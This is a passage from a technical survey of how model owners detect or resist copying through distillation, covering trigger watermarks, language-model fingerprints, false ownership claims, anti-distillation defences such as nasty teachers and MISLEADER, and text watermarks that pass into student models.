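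Across six tests with images and spoken words, an average of 38% of entangled triggers still worked in the student, after allowing for chance, compared with 6% of ordinary ones. The owner's model lost 0.81 percentage points of accuracy on average and 3 at worst. Pruning the student until fewer than 20% of the triggers worked lowered its accuracy by more than 40 points. Fewer triggers worked in the student on harder tasks, with only about a fifth still working on two collections of small colour photographs. Jia and colleagues calculated that an owner could still establish ownership with 95% confidence in fewer than 100 queries, a standard that would wrongly implicate one innocent model in 20.

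All of these models were classifiers with a short list of labels. A student trained on a language model's output learns from whole sentences, so the model's owner can instead try to pass a mark to the student through the generated text.

### Fingerprints added to language models

To identify copied model files, researchers adapted triggers to language models and usually called the result a fingerprint. *Instructional Fingerprinting* trains a model to answer ten secret keys with the Japanese word for hedgehog. Each key is a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". The training data also includes fifty ordinary instructions to keep the model from producing nonsense. Adding the fingerprint to a 13-billion-parameter model took less than a minute on one graphics processor.

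The researchers fingerprinted 11 models and then fine-tuned them on public collections of instructions and conversations, as a customer or thief might. When they had planted the keys by adjusting all the parameters, 32% to 78% of the keys still worked after fine-tuning, depending on the model.

In another version, they changed only the table of numbers that represent each token, and trained a small extra module, called an adapter, that the owner keeps private. Every key then survived in all 11 models. But the owner needs a suspect model's file to check it, because the check combines the suspect's token table with the adapter and the rest of the original model.

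For suspect models behind an API, the researchers wrote the keys as a more natural conversation and trained the model only on the reply. They tried this on four models, each fine-tuned on three datasets. All the keys still worked in 11 of the 12 cases, and 75% of them did in the other. In one case, though, 36% of inputs that resembled a key also produced the secret word, which would make the fingerprint easier for a thief to discover.

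*RAFP* (2025) gives a mathematical reason why a model's answers to very unusual prompts might outlast fine-tuning. Let g be the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make the fingerprint answer more likely, and gᵢ the corresponding direction for training example i. One small step of size η on that example changes the log-probability of the fingerprint answer by roughly

η(g · gᵢ)

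The product g · gᵢ is near zero when the two directions are nearly perpendicular. Most fine-tuning examples are ordinary text and few resemble a rare prompt, so together they have little effect on the model's response to it. This argument applies to small parameter changes, so it is weaker against a thief who fine-tunes heavily or trains specifically to remove fingerprints.

These methods did worse in later tests. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that two rounds of fine-tuning completely erased Chain & Hash, a method by Mark Russinovich and Ahmed Salem that uses cryptography to choose the secret answers, and made the version of Instructional Fingerprinting that adjusts all parameters unreliable. Merging did more damage. A thief can combine a stolen model's parameters with those of another model that has the same architecture, which dilutes any mark found in only one of them. When the researchers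 merged a fingerprinted LLaMA2 with a mathematics model, both older fingerprints quickly disappeared, while KinGuard's own stayed near 100% under four merging methods. The researchers were comparing rival methods with their own, so the exact gap should be treated with some caution. But *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) also found the older methods weak, reporting average success rates of 52.1% for Instructional Fingerprinting and 58.3% for Chain & Hash across 48 modified models.

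Quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer digits to save memory, seems a milder threat. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that fingerprints whose parameters were generated from a text prompt remained effective after quantisation. Most of the models tested also kept them after fine-tuning on general instructions or medical conversations.

The keys also look strange. *ImF* (2025) points out that their answers have little to do with their questions, unlike a model's normal replies. A thief who runs the model behind an API could filter out gibberish before it reaches the model. In KinGuard's tests, deleting even 5% or 10% of the characters in each key was enough to show that trigger-based methods are fragile. Newer methods also try to change the model less. *PREE* (2025) reports that adding 100 fingerprint items shifted benchmark scores by less than 0.01 on average and altered 3%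 of parameters, compared with 80% for Instructional Fingerprinting and Chain & Hash.

### Fingerprints already present

A model released without a mark may still be recognisable. HuRef, a method by Zeng and colleagues, relies on the overall direction of a language model's parameters, which changes little after pretraining. A thief could disguise that direction by changing the parameters in ways that don't alter the model's answers, as in the doubling and halving trick that Jagielski and colleagues described. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, explains that HuRef therefore uses combinations of parameters that such changes don't affect. In the simplest case, doubling a weight of 3 and halving the next weight, 4, gives 6 and 2, but their product is still 12.

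*REEF* (2024) compares two models' activations, the internal numbers that each model computes when it reads a text. An investigator can list how similarly one model represents each pair of texts, do the same for the other model, and compare the lists. Reordering the units inside either model changes neither list, so the investigator needn't match the two models' units one by one. According to *ImF*, REEF withstands repeated fine-tuning, pruning and merging as well as reordering.

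A third approach uses a model's internal representations of requests it should refuse. At each layer, the investigator averages the activations for harmful prompts and for harmless ones, then subtracts one average from the other. The resulting directions serve as the fingerprint. In the comparison of 48 modified models, this method identified the right base model every time, as did HuRef and REEF.

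That perfect score isn't directly comparable with the 52.1% and 58.3% for added fingerprints. The three methods had to pick the most similar base model from six families, while the added fingerprints had to make the model produce a secret answer. The six-family test also doesn't cover suspects from outside those families. All three methods need the suspect's parameters or activations, whereas Instructional Fingerprinting and Chain & Hash can work through an API.

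More recent tests make the weight-based methods look a little less secure. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (October 2026) reports that two weight-based similarity scores fell clearly for some fine-tuned models, while its own measure stayed close to 1 for all of them. A lower score need not cause a mistake if unrelated models score lower still, but it narrows the gap between copied and unrelated models that an accusation depends on. Researchers have also tested a wider range of attacks. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) covers quantisation to 8 and 4 bits and two pruning methods that remove up to half the weights, and *AttnDiff* (2026) includes distillation and deliberate attempts to suppress the fingerprint.

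These methods identify the base model well, which helps whoever pretrained it but not the many companies whose secrets are in their fine-tuning. If a competitor legitimately started from the same base, showing that both models descend from LLaMA2 would not prove theft. These companies need fingerprints of their own, which they would probably have to add.

### False claims

An owner who is sure a model was stolen still has to convince others, and an accuser may be lying. A dishonest company could study a rival's finished model, make up triggers to fit its answers, and present them as an old watermark. To prevent this, Adi and colleagues proposed that owners publish a cryptographic commitment to their triggers in advance, on a time-stamped public record. The commitment hides the triggers and prevents the owner from changing them later. Anyone who invents triggers after seeing a rival's model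 will have a commitment dated too late to support the claim.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues found a way to make false accusations despite the time stamp. A small amount of chosen noise can make a neural network mislabel an image, and the same noise often works on other networks trained for the same task. The accuser trains several models, finds noise that makes all of them mislabel images, and registers the altered images with their wrong labels. A model that a rival later builds independently is likely to give the same wrong labels. The one-in-17-million calculation above no longer applies, because the accuser didn't draw the labels at random.

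In tests on ten-label image classifiers, an independent model with a different architecture and different training data gave the accuser's label for 94.3% of such triggers. Under Adi and colleagues' scheme, a judge who set the threshold midway between the match rates of independent models and real copies would have required only 29%. False claims passed a threshold set this way in all six watermark and fingerprint schemes tested, including entangled watermarks. They also succeeded against Amazon's commercial face-analysis service, where 68.4% of triggers matched. Making the triggers took less than 20 minutes, not counting the time to train the accuser's own models. An accuser using a model with 75% accuracy could falsely claim ownership of one with 86.3%.

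*FIT-Print* (2025) reports the same weakness in three more fingerprinting methods. It attributes this to their checking only whether two models behave alike, and proposes requiring a suspect model's outputs to match a specific target instead.

These experiments used image classifiers, but a false claim against a language model could be cruder. If the registered key were a riddle about a small spiny animal, any competent model would answer "hedgehog". A judge could expose the false claim by giving the riddle to unrelated models. *Instructional Fingerprinting* acknowledges that preventing false claims might require a trusted third party.

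Liu, Zhang and colleagues recommend a similar check: the judge trains several independent models and rejects the claim if the triggers wrongly flag all of them as stolen. An accuser with access to the judge's models could design triggers that don't flag them, so the judge would have to limit claims or charge for them. Alternatively, the judge could choose the triggers. Every owner using a watermark would then have to involve the judge before releasing a model, whereas a fingerprint taken from the finished model would let the judge wait until there is a dispute.

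Model builders can also protect themselves by training on noisy images. In one test, this cut the accuser's matches from 94.3% to 32.5%, but it lowered the model's accuracy by about three points and made training 3 to 30 times longer. Registration is still worthwhile because without it an accuser can tailor triggers to one rival, which the judge's check on independent models won't detect. However, Liu, Zhang and colleagues knew of no existing model that had been time-stamped.

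A more ambitious reply is to attach a mathematical guarantee to the verdict. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CREDIT*, consider students trained through an API. The owner adds random noise to the model's embeddings, the internal numbers from which it computes its answers. The test then estimates the mutual information between the owner's embeddings and the suspect's, which measures how much one set reveals about the other. Unrelated models should share little information and a student should share a lot. Shen and colleagues prove that no model can share more than

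β = nΔ²/(2σ²)

where n is the number of inputs, Δ is the largest distance between the embeddings of neighbouring inputs, and σ is the size of the noise. They place the threshold for an accusation somewhat below β, and nearer to it the more queries the thief could have made.

They also bound the chance of an error in either direction. The bounds shrink exponentially with the number of test inputs, so if one set limits the chance of error to 1%, a set twice as large limits it to 0.01%. On image classifiers, the method separated students from independent models perfectly, while four older schemes all did far worse. The noise lowered the classifiers' accuracy by about one percentage point or less.

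The certified guarantee limits only the risk that a measurement lands on the wrong side of the threshold when the true value lies on the right side. It does not prove that every student's true value lies above the threshold or that every innocent model's lies below it. Shen and colleagues rely on experiments for that, and they tested images and graphs, not language models. The test also requires the suspect's embeddings, which are not available through an API that returns only text.

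## Ensembles and distilled stand-ins, 2020–2025

A watermark helps an owner only after someone has made a copy. Around 2020, researchers began trying to prevent copying through an API by answering some or all queries with something other than the original model. Nearly all of their experiments used image classifiers, and there is much less evidence for language models.

### Wrong answers for suspicious queries

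Suppose a company sells access to a model that recognises dog breeds. A thief with few dog photographs might send it cat photographs instead and train a student model on the breeds it returns. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, noticed that a classifier is usually less confident about such pictures, so they use the highest probability in each answer, y_max, to judge whether a query resembles the training data. To widen the gap in confidence, they also train the classifier to spread its probabilities evenly across the classes when it receives pictures from an unrelated collection.

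Their defence mixes the answers of two models:

y′ = (1 − α)f(x) + αf̂(x), where α = 1/(1 + exp(1000(y_max − τ)))

Here f is the original classifier, τ is a threshold, and f̂ is a "misinformation model" trained to give the right label a low probability. The factor of 1,000 makes the formula behave almost like a switch. If τ is 0.90 and y_max is 0.91, α is about 0.00005 and the customer gets almost exactly f's answer. If y_max is 0.89, α is about 0.99995 and nearly the whole answer comes from f̂.

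In one test, a thief sent 50,000 general photographs to a classifier that recognised 17 kinds of flower, then trained a student model on its answers. The student was right 14.3% of the time under Kariyappa and Qureshi's defence and 63.6% of the time under Prediction Poisoning, an earlier defence that distorts every answer. But both defences lowered the provider's own accuracy to about 91%, from 98.2% without a defence. At milder settings, Kariyappa and Qureshi report that their defence reduced the student's accuracy by up to 40% while reducing the provider's by less than 0.5%.

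This defence gives some customers much worse answers. Someone who submits a blurred photograph of a dog would normally get an uncertain answer that might still be right, but the defence replaces it with one designed to be wrong.

A thief might also try to keep only the confident answers, since those are more likely to come from the original model. Kariyappa and Qureshi reply that the provider can make both models look equally confident, and that the thief would need many more queries anyway because so few of the thief's images get an answer from the original.

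### Five models that disagree

In *Protecting DNNs from Theft Using an Ensemble of Diverse Models*, Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2021) did away with both the detector and the deliberately false answers. They trained five classifiers together, rewarding them for giving the right label to normal pictures and for disagreeing about unrelated ones. They measured disagreement with the cosine similarity between two lists of probabilities, which is 1 if the lists are identical and 0 if they have no label in common. The diversity part of the loss adds this up over every pair of models, a and b:

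ln Σ exp(cos(y_a, y_b))

Five models make ten pairs, so the loss is ln(10e), or about 3.3, when all five agree completely, and ln 10, or about 2.3, when no two favour any of the same labels.

Only one of the five models answers each query. A secret function chooses the model based on the picture's content, so the same picture always goes to the same model. In the dog-breed example, every model labels a beagle correctly, but one may label most cats as poodles while another labels them as huskies. The thief then receives "poodle" for one cat and "husky" for another that looks much the same. A student model can fit these answers only by learning sharp distinctions that have nothing to do with dogs, and it does badly on real dogs.

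The table gives accuracy on genuine test pictures. In the last column, the thief sent five altered versions of each picture, hoping to reach different models, and averaged the answers.

| Protected classifier | Single model | Diverse ensemble | Student of single model | Student of ensemble | Student after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.5% | 99.5% | 90.2% | 51.3% | 72.0% |
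| Ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | 94.8% | 94.4% | 85.4% | 68.5% | 63.9% |
| A hundred kinds of object (CIFAR-100) | 74.9% | 74.8% | 53.0% | 41.2% | 51.0% |
| Seventeen kinds of flower | 95.2% | 95.2% | 69.9% | 30.2% | 54.8% |

Customers lost almost nothing from the defense. The averaging attack needs five times as many queries. The researchers tried to block it by using a small network, trained on an unrelated task, as the secret function. Rotating or brightening a picture seldom changes that network's output, so most altered versions go to the same model as the original. Averaging still removed most of the protection on CIFAR-100 and more than half of it on the flower dataset.

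The models in an ensemble have to be trained to disagree. When Kariyappa and colleagues used five models without the diversity loss, a CIFAR-10 student reached 84.3% accuracy, hardly worse than the student of a single model.

Both defences depend on thieves sending unusual queries, an assumption that general chatbots have since undermined. A thief with real photographs of dogs would get correct and consistent answers from either system. The 2021 experiments hint at this weakness. One attack started with about 150 genuine examples of the kind the classifier was built for and altered them slightly. Against a classifier of clothing pictures, it produced a student with 73.3% accuracy without the defence and 72.3% with it.

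Because the five models agree about realistic pictures of clothing, the provider's accuracy on normal pictures was never at risk in that attack, but the models could also do little to confuse the thief.

### Teachers that are hard to learn from

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, considered a better-equipped thief, who has the same training pictures as the provider and the correct labels too. Such a thief wants the teacher for the extra information in its wrong answers, such as the teacher's preference for "Sydney" over "banana" in the earlier example. Ma and colleagues tried to spoil that information while keeping the first choice correct. They first train a normal network, then train a second one, the "nasty teacher", with the loss

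L = CE(nasty, correct label) − ωT² · KL(nasty‖normal)

CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the correct label gets a high probability. Because of the minus sign, the loss falls as the nasty teacher's outputs at temperature T move away from the normal network's. The weight ω, between 0.004 and 0.01, keeps this effect from overwhelming the first term. The resulting network still ranks the correct label first but also gives high probabilities to some wrong labels. For a picture of a bird, it may rate "dog" as almost as likely as "bird".

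On CIFAR-100, a nasty teacher was 77.42% accurate, compared with 77.44% for its normal counterpart. A small student, MobileNetV2, reached 73.11% after learning from the normal teacher and 3.45% after learning from the nasty one. Larger students lost less accuracy, and one with the teacher's own architecture fell only from 79.03% to 74.81%.

These figures overstate the defence's strength, because MobileNetV2 reached 69.12% with no teacher. A thief who noticed the collapse could train without the teacher and lose only four points. The nasty teacher's top predictions are also as accurate as ever, so a thief with unlabelled pictures could discard the probabilities and train on the top predictions as labels.

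*Distilling the Undistillable* (Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to recover the probabilities as well. One starts by raising the temperature, T. Suppose a nasty teacher gives a logit of 10 to the correct label, 9 to a false one and 0 to a third. At T = 4 the probabilities are 53.7%, 41.9% and 4.4%, so the student learns that the first two labels are nearly interchangeable. At T = 50 they are 35.7%, 35.0% and 29.3%. The thief then averages these with the known correct answer, which gives 67.9%, 17.5% and 14.6%. The correct label is again well ahead, and the false one is barely above the third.

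The other method uses the defence's own training technique against it. The thief trains a new model to give correct labels while differing from the nasty teacher, then another that differs from the new model, and so on. Each model has false peaks in different places, so averaging their outputs weakens the peaks and leaves the similarities between classes that the models share. On CIFAR-100, the divergence from the original teacher's outputs fell from 14.6 to 5.8.

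In Jandial and colleagues' version of the MobileNetV2 experiment, both methods produced students with about 71% accuracy, compared with 3.15% for ordinary distillation from the nasty teacher and 72.75% for ordinary distillation from the normal one. The thief therefore recovered most of the accuracy that the defence was meant to withhold.

The idea has since returned in language models. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, fine-tune a finished teacher by reinforcement learning, with the objective

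task reward − β · KL(new‖original) + η · KL(new‖proxy student)

The first two terms keep the teacher capable and close to its original behaviour. If η is positive, the third term rewards the teacher for writing text to which a typical student would assign low probability, which makes the teacher harder to distil. A negative η makes the teacher easier to distil, which suits a company training its own small models. Zhan and colleagues report that students of the resistant teachers collapsed on mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following tasks, while the teachers kept their performance.

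Their analysis concerns students that learn from the teacher's probabilities, which many commercial APIs hide. It also suggests that ordinary teachers can mislead students. They had a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters write several answers to each question in a difficult knowledge test. For questions where it gave both right and wrong answers, a 32-billion-parameter teacher's probabilities favoured a wrong one about 66% of the time.

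### A stand-in trained against a simulated thief

*MISLEADER* tries to dispense with the assumption that thieves send unusual queries. Its stand-ins answer every query in the same way, whoever sends it, and the researchers train them against a simulated thief. They want a stand-in d that maximises

U(f, d; P) − λ · U(s, f; Q)

where f is the original model, s is the thief's student, P is the normal inputs and Q is the thief's queries. U measures agreement between two models on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much customers' interests should yield to security. The problem has two levels because s depends on d: the thief trains s to imitate whatever stand-in the provider chooses. To score one candidate stand-in exactly, the provider would have to train a complete student from it.

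The provider also doesn't know Q. The researchers approximate it by cropping, flipping, distorting and recolouring their own training pictures. They then train the two models in turn. For each batch of pictures, the simulated thief first takes one or more steps towards matching the stand-in on the altered pictures. The stand-in then takes a step to reduce

L = L_defence − λ · L_thief

L_thief is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models on the altered pictures, so subtracting it pushes the stand-in away from its imitator. L_defence is a standard distillation loss on the unaltered pictures:

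L_defence = (1 − α) · CE(d, correct label) + αT² · KL(f‖d)

Here α balances the original model's guidance against the correct labels. The researchers tried values from 0.001 to 0.1 for λ, the weight on resisting theft, so training gives far more weight to imitating the original.

The stated goal is to penalise a student for agreeing with the original, but L_thief measures agreement with the stand-in. Training could therefore make the stand-in agree less with its current student without making that student any worse at recognising cats. The stand-in also stops changing once the provider puts it into service, which gives a real thief a fixed target. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the method works.

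The researchers protected a network called ResNet34 with three stand-ins of different designs: ResNet18, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121. They chose different designs because a student copies a model best when it has the same architecture, and no student can match all three. The system answers each query with the average of the three sets of probabilities, a method known as soft voting. This example uses two members and three labels:

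| Picture | Label | Member A | Member B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's photograph of a cat | cat | 90% | 86% | 88% |
| | dog | 8% | 10% | 9% |
| | truck | 2% | 4% | 3% |
| Thief's artificial picture | cat | 50% | 20% | 35% |
| | dog | 45% | 10% | 27.5% |
| | truck | 5% | 70% | 37.5% |

A customer gets much the same answer from either member of the ensemble as from both together, but a thief gets a nearly even split that matches neither member's answer, so a student model trained on it learns little about cats or trucks.

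The main tests used attackers that generate their own images. One attack learns from the model's full output probabilities, and another learns from the chosen label alone. The ranges cover three student architectures.

| Protected classifier | What the thief uses | Queries | Student of original | Student of MISLEADER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | probabilities | 2 million | 94.6–98.8% | 11.8–15.9% |
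| CIFAR-10 | probabilities | 20 million | 73.9–87.4% | 31.7–40.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | labels | 8 million | 68.9–84.7% | 60.4–71.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | probabilities | 200 million | 27.3–58.7% | 4.9–15.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | labels | 10 million | 62.7–72.6% | 45.8–55.8% |

Guessing would score about 10% on MNIST, so the defence nearly defeated that attack. The results for labels matter more, because a thief who receives probabilities can always discard them and use only the labels. On CIFAR-10, switching to the label-only attack would raise the best student's accuracy from 40.7% to 71.0% with fewer queries. Against a sensible thief, the defence therefore lowers the student's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 8 to 14 points, rather than the 35 to 47 suggested by the attack on probabilities.

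Customers lost no accuracy. The ensemble scored 95.46% on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.91% for the original, and 78.15% on CIFAR-100, compared with 76.71%.

The researchers also tested a thief who sends real pictures. This student's accuracy fell from 85.39% to 54.85% on CIFAR-10 and from 53.04% to 28.76% on CIFAR-100. The comparison's figures for the undefended model and the Ensemble of Diverse Models are identical to those Kariyappa and colleagues published in 2021 for a classifier with a different architecture. If the researchers took them from that paper, the comparison mixes results from different architectures.

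Further experiments varied the architectures and the number of queries. Students copied a single stand-in best when they shared its design, which supports mixing designs. The defence kept its advantage as thieves sent more queries. None of the experiments removed the simulated thief while keeping the three stand-ins, so it is unclear how much of the protection comes from the two-level training and how much from combining three different networks.

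The paper's mathematical guarantee is also weaker than it may sound. It considers the difference between a student's average error on real inputs and on the thief's artificial ones, and proves that this difference is at most

2ρL · W₁(P, P_g)

W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the artificial inputs P_g would have to move to become the real inputs P. The constants ρ and L limit how quickly the loss and the models' outputs can change. The researchers argue that an ensemble may make theft harder by increasing the Wasserstein distance. But the formula only gives an upper limit on how badly the student does on real inputs, so raising that limit doesn't guarantee that the student does worse.

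A more basic difficulty arises if the thief has the same kind of pictures as the customers. The stand-ins must match the original's answers on those pictures for the service to stay useful, so a student trained to match the stand-ins there will also match the original. *MISLEADER* doesn't need to detect unusual queries, but it still works better when the thief's pictures differ from the customers'.

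### Whether an ensemble teaches better

Combining models may even help the thief. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean developed distillation partly to compress an ensemble into one model, which makes sense only if an ensemble is a good teacher. *MISLEADER* itself cites research in which students trained on ensembles outperformed the original teacher, and uses it to explain why customers' accuracy rose. A thief who sent realistic queries would get the same smoother, more accurate probabilities.

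In the other experiments, averaging also helped Jandial and colleagues recover a teacher's hidden probabilities, and it helped the simulated thief get past the Ensemble of Diverse Models on three of the five collections. Kariyappa and colleagues avoided averaging for this reason and let one model answer each query. An ensemble seems to hinder a thief when its members disagree about the thief's queries, but it is probably a good teacher when they agree.

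Ensembles also need more computation, though the amount depends on the design. The Ensemble of Diverse Models takes five times as much computation to train, but each query runs only one full model, plus a small network that added about 2.5% to the computation in one test. Soft voting runs every member on every query. *Isolation and Induction* (2023) describes earlier defences as computationally heavy, with poor trade-offs. In a language model, soft voting would have to average the members' probabilities before choosing each token, so the members would need a shared vocabulary. Three members of equal size would need roughly three times the computation of one for every answer.

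It isn't clear that the method would work on text. Cropping and recolouring have no direct equivalent in a prompt, so a provider would need another way to imitate a thief's queries. An API that returns only text also resembles the label-only tests, where the protection was weakest. *Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) proposes a different defence for text APIs, which steers suspected thieves towards true but useless facts. Dong also worked on *MISLEADER*, but the newer paper's main comparison omits it and covers four other defences.

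### Serving only a smaller model

A provider can use distillation more simply, by training a smaller model on the original's outputs and giving customers access only to the smaller one. Queries to the small model can't reveal the large one's parameters, and a thief can't copy any ability that the small model failed to learn. The same applies if the provider installs the small model on phones and someone copies the file. This protection holds regardless of which queries the thief sends or how many.

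When a provider serves a distilled student instead of the original model, customers lose whatever the smaller model can't do. The experiments by Ma and colleagues happen to show how much this loss varies. Their best normal CIFAR-100 classifier was right 81.85% of the time. A ResNet-18 student of that classifier reached 80.84%, so a provider could have served it and lost only about one percentage point of accuracy. A MobileNetV2 student, which is better suited to a phone, reached only 72.43%. Customers lose little with the ResNet-18 student, but a thief who copies it also gets nearly all of the original's accuracy. Serving a student therefore protects the original only to the extent that it withholds some of the original's ability from customers.

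The DeepSeek student that beat o1-mini shows how much ability a smaller model can keep, since it has only about a twentieth as many parameters as its teacher, R1. If DeepSeek had released only its students, outsiders could not have extracted from them the abilities that only R1 had, but they could still have fine-tuned the students or trained other models on the students' reasoning traces. DeepSeek also released R1, so it gained no secrecy from having smaller versions.

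The small model also doesn't set a firm limit on what a thief can build. Ma and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 classifier that reached 78.12% accuracy by itself and 79.94% when it also learned from a smaller ResNet-18, which scored only 77.44%. In the second case, the ResNet-50 learned from the correct labels as well as the ResNet-18's probabilities. A thief with a strong base model and good data might likewise use a weaker stand-in to improve a model that is already better.

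If the provider also sells access to the large model, a thief can query it instead of the small one. Withholding the large model makes most sense when the small one is good enough for the work customers pay for, as it may be for a narrow task on a phone. A company that competes on having the most capable model would lose its main selling point by withholding it.

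## Marks in generated text that pass to a copy, 2022–2026

A provider that keeps selling its best model through an API can still watermark the model's answers. Unlike a trigger hidden in the model, the watermark is in the text used to train a student model. A student trained to imitate the provider's model may therefore reproduce the watermark, and the provider can check the student's output for it.

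### Counting green tokens

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known scheme in 2023. Before the model picks each token, the provider's software uses a secret key and the last few tokens to select a pseudorandom part of the vocabulary, called the green list. It adds a constant, δ, to the logit of every green token and then samples as usual. Green tokens become more common, but the list changes at every step, so a reader without the key sees no pattern.

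Someone with the key can rebuild the lists and count. If green tokens make up a share γ of the vocabulary, about γT of the T tokens in an unmarked text should be green. The z-score measures how far the actual count, G, exceeds that number:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose a text has 200 tokens, γ is 0.25 and 80 tokens are green. The expected number is 50 and the standard deviation is about 6.12, so z is 30/6.12, or 4.9. The p-value is the probability that unmarked text would score at least this high. It is about one in two million if calculated from a bell curve. The exact binomial calculation gives one in 450,000, because the bell curve is slightly too low this far from the centre. Either figure is strong evidence that the text carries the mark.

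The mark passes to a student through ordinary fine-tuning. If "hot" is green after the words "the tea was" and "warm" is not, the teacher writes "hot" more often than it otherwise would, and a student trained on enough such sentences acquires the same preference. The student learns these preferences only for the contexts in its training data and doesn't learn the key, so its bias is much weaker than the teacher's.

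A faint bias takes more text to detect. If 27% of a student's tokens are green instead of 25%, 200 tokens give a z-score of only 0.65, but 20,000 tokens give 6.5. Repeating the same phrase a hundred times adds no evidence beyond the first, so careful tests count each combination of context and token only once.

How well the student learns the watermark also depends on the window, the number of earlier tokens that determine the green list. With a one-token window, the same contexts recur often, but with a three-token window most contexts are rare, so the student has fewer chances to learn the teacher's bias toward certain tokens in each.

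### Signals meant for students

In 2022, Xuandong Zhao, Lei Li and Yu-Xiang Wang designed "distillation-resistant watermarking" to detect models trained on another model's outputs. The method adds a small wave to the probabilities that a text classifier returns. In 2023 they adapted it to models that write text and called the result GINSEW.

The provider first splits the vocabulary into two secret groups. A secret function then turns each context into a number x, and the total probability of the first group, P, becomes

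P′ = (P + ε(1 + cos(fx))) / (1 + 2ε)

where f is a secret frequency and ε sets the strength of the signal. If P is 50% and ε is 0.1, P′ is 58.3% when the cosine is 1, 50% when it is 0 and 41.7% when it is −1. The second group moves the opposite way, so the probabilities still add up to 100%. The changes look random to anyone who doesn't know the groups, the function and the frequency. To test a suspect, the owner arranges its token probabilities by x and measures how strongly they rise and fall at the secret frequency, compared with other frequencies.

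In 2024 Tom Sander and four co-authors found that an ordinary text watermark, with no special design, leaves a detectable trace in models trained on the marked text. They called such text "radioactive". With access to the suspect model's parameters, they detected training on marked instructions with a p-value below 10⁻⁵ even when only 5% of the training text was marked. Much of the later work tries to get similarly clear results when the suspect is available only through an API.

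### Marks that leave the odds unchanged

The green list costs some quality because it makes the model write tokens that it would otherwise have passed over. Newer schemes keep the model's probabilities and change only where the randomness comes from. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, build on one that Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022. The key and the preceding tokens give every candidate token v a pseudorandom number Rᵥ between 0 and 1. If the model gives v the probability pᵥ, it writes the token with the highest value of

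Rᵥ^(1/pᵥ)

Suppose "hot" has a probability of 0.6 and a random draw of 0.3, while "warm" has a probability of 0.4 and a draw of 0.5. Raising each draw to the power of 1 divided by the word's probability gives 0.134 for "hot" and 0.177 for "warm", so the model writes "warm", which has the higher value. Over many such contexts, the model still chooses "hot" 60% of the time. But the chosen tokens tend to have high draws, and anyone with the key can recompute those draws. The detector adds up −ln(1 − R) over the tokens in the text, where R is each token's draw. The average is 1 per token in unmarked text and higher in marked text.

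If the model is certain of the next token, it picks that token regardless of the watermark's random draw, so the token gives the detector no signal. Sander and colleagues prove that the expected signal grows with the model's uncertainty. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) makes the same point about code and factual passages, which leave the model fewer free choices. This is awkward for a provider worried about distillation, since code and mathematics are among the abilities a copier is likely to want.

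Another drawback of Aaronson's scheme is that the same prompt always produces the same answer. *TextSeal* restores variety by switching at random between two keys. In 6,000 side-by-side comparisons in five languages, people noticed no difference in quality, and the marked model kept its scores on 12 benchmarks. The watermark added at most 0.3% to sampling time.

Many providers now have a legal reason to mark text. Anthropic began watermarking Claude's answers in August 2026 to comply with the EU's AI Act, and about 190 organisations have signed the accompanying code of practice. Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method from the same family as *TextSeal*. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the mark covers answers sent through the API and through cloud partners worldwide, but it may be unreliable on six older models when a customer changes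 the sampling settings. A company that already marks its text can look for the mark in other people's models with no further loss of quality.

### Choosing tokens a student will absorb

A provider could also accept some loss of quality in return for a mark that students absorb more readily. The green list promotes all green tokens equally, including many that a student would almost never write. In Xu, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, the provider instead uses a small "proxy" model to guess which tokens a student would find likely. If the proxy gives token t the probability q, and gives all the green tokens together the probability L, the change to the teacher's logit is proportional to

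q(1 − L) for a green token, and −qL for any other

For "the tea was", the two schemes might compare like this:

| Next token | Proxy's probability | Green? | Green list adds | Antidistillation fingerprinting adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 50% | yes | δ | 0.245λ |
| warm | 40% | no | 0 | −0.204λ |
| sweet | 9% | no | 0 | −0.046λ |
| torrid | 1% | yes | δ | 0.005λ |

λ sets the strength. The green list gives "torrid" as large a boost as "hot", which makes the teacher's prose odder without teaching the student much. The newer formula mostly moves probability from "warm" to "hot".

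Xu and colleagues derive the formula by estimating how much one step of fine-tuning on each token would raise the proxy's probability of writing green tokens. An exact answer would require a separate calculation for every token in the vocabulary. They avoid this by assuming that a training step on one token's logit does not change the other logits, which holds exactly only if just the last layer is trained.

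Tests of the method used a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek teacher and 3-billion-parameter students from the Qwen and Llama families. The students learned from answers to 7,473 school mathematics problems or 8,192 conversation prompts. A coding test used a different teacher and 674 problems. At equal teacher accuracy on the mathematics problems, the new method lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01. It also gave a better trade-off in conversation and coding, and when the student and proxy came from different families.

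A p-value threshold of 0.01 would still implicate one innocent model in a hundred, and stronger marks make the marked model less accurate. In an experiment with partly marked training data, the researchers chose settings that gave the teacher an accuracy of 52% under their method and 47% under the green list. A provider is unlikely to accept such a loss for all its customers, and Xu and colleagues expect it to mark only the requests it suspects of being part of an extraction attempt, which again requires it to detect suspicious queries.

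Their p-values are at least cautious. If the suspect writes green tokens at a rate g in n different contexts, they use

p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

With γ at 0.5, a rate of 52% over 10,000 contexts gives a probability of 0.0003, about ten times the value from a z-score. The formula overstates the chance of a coincidence, so its errors favour the accused.

### Looking for a direction instead of counting tokens

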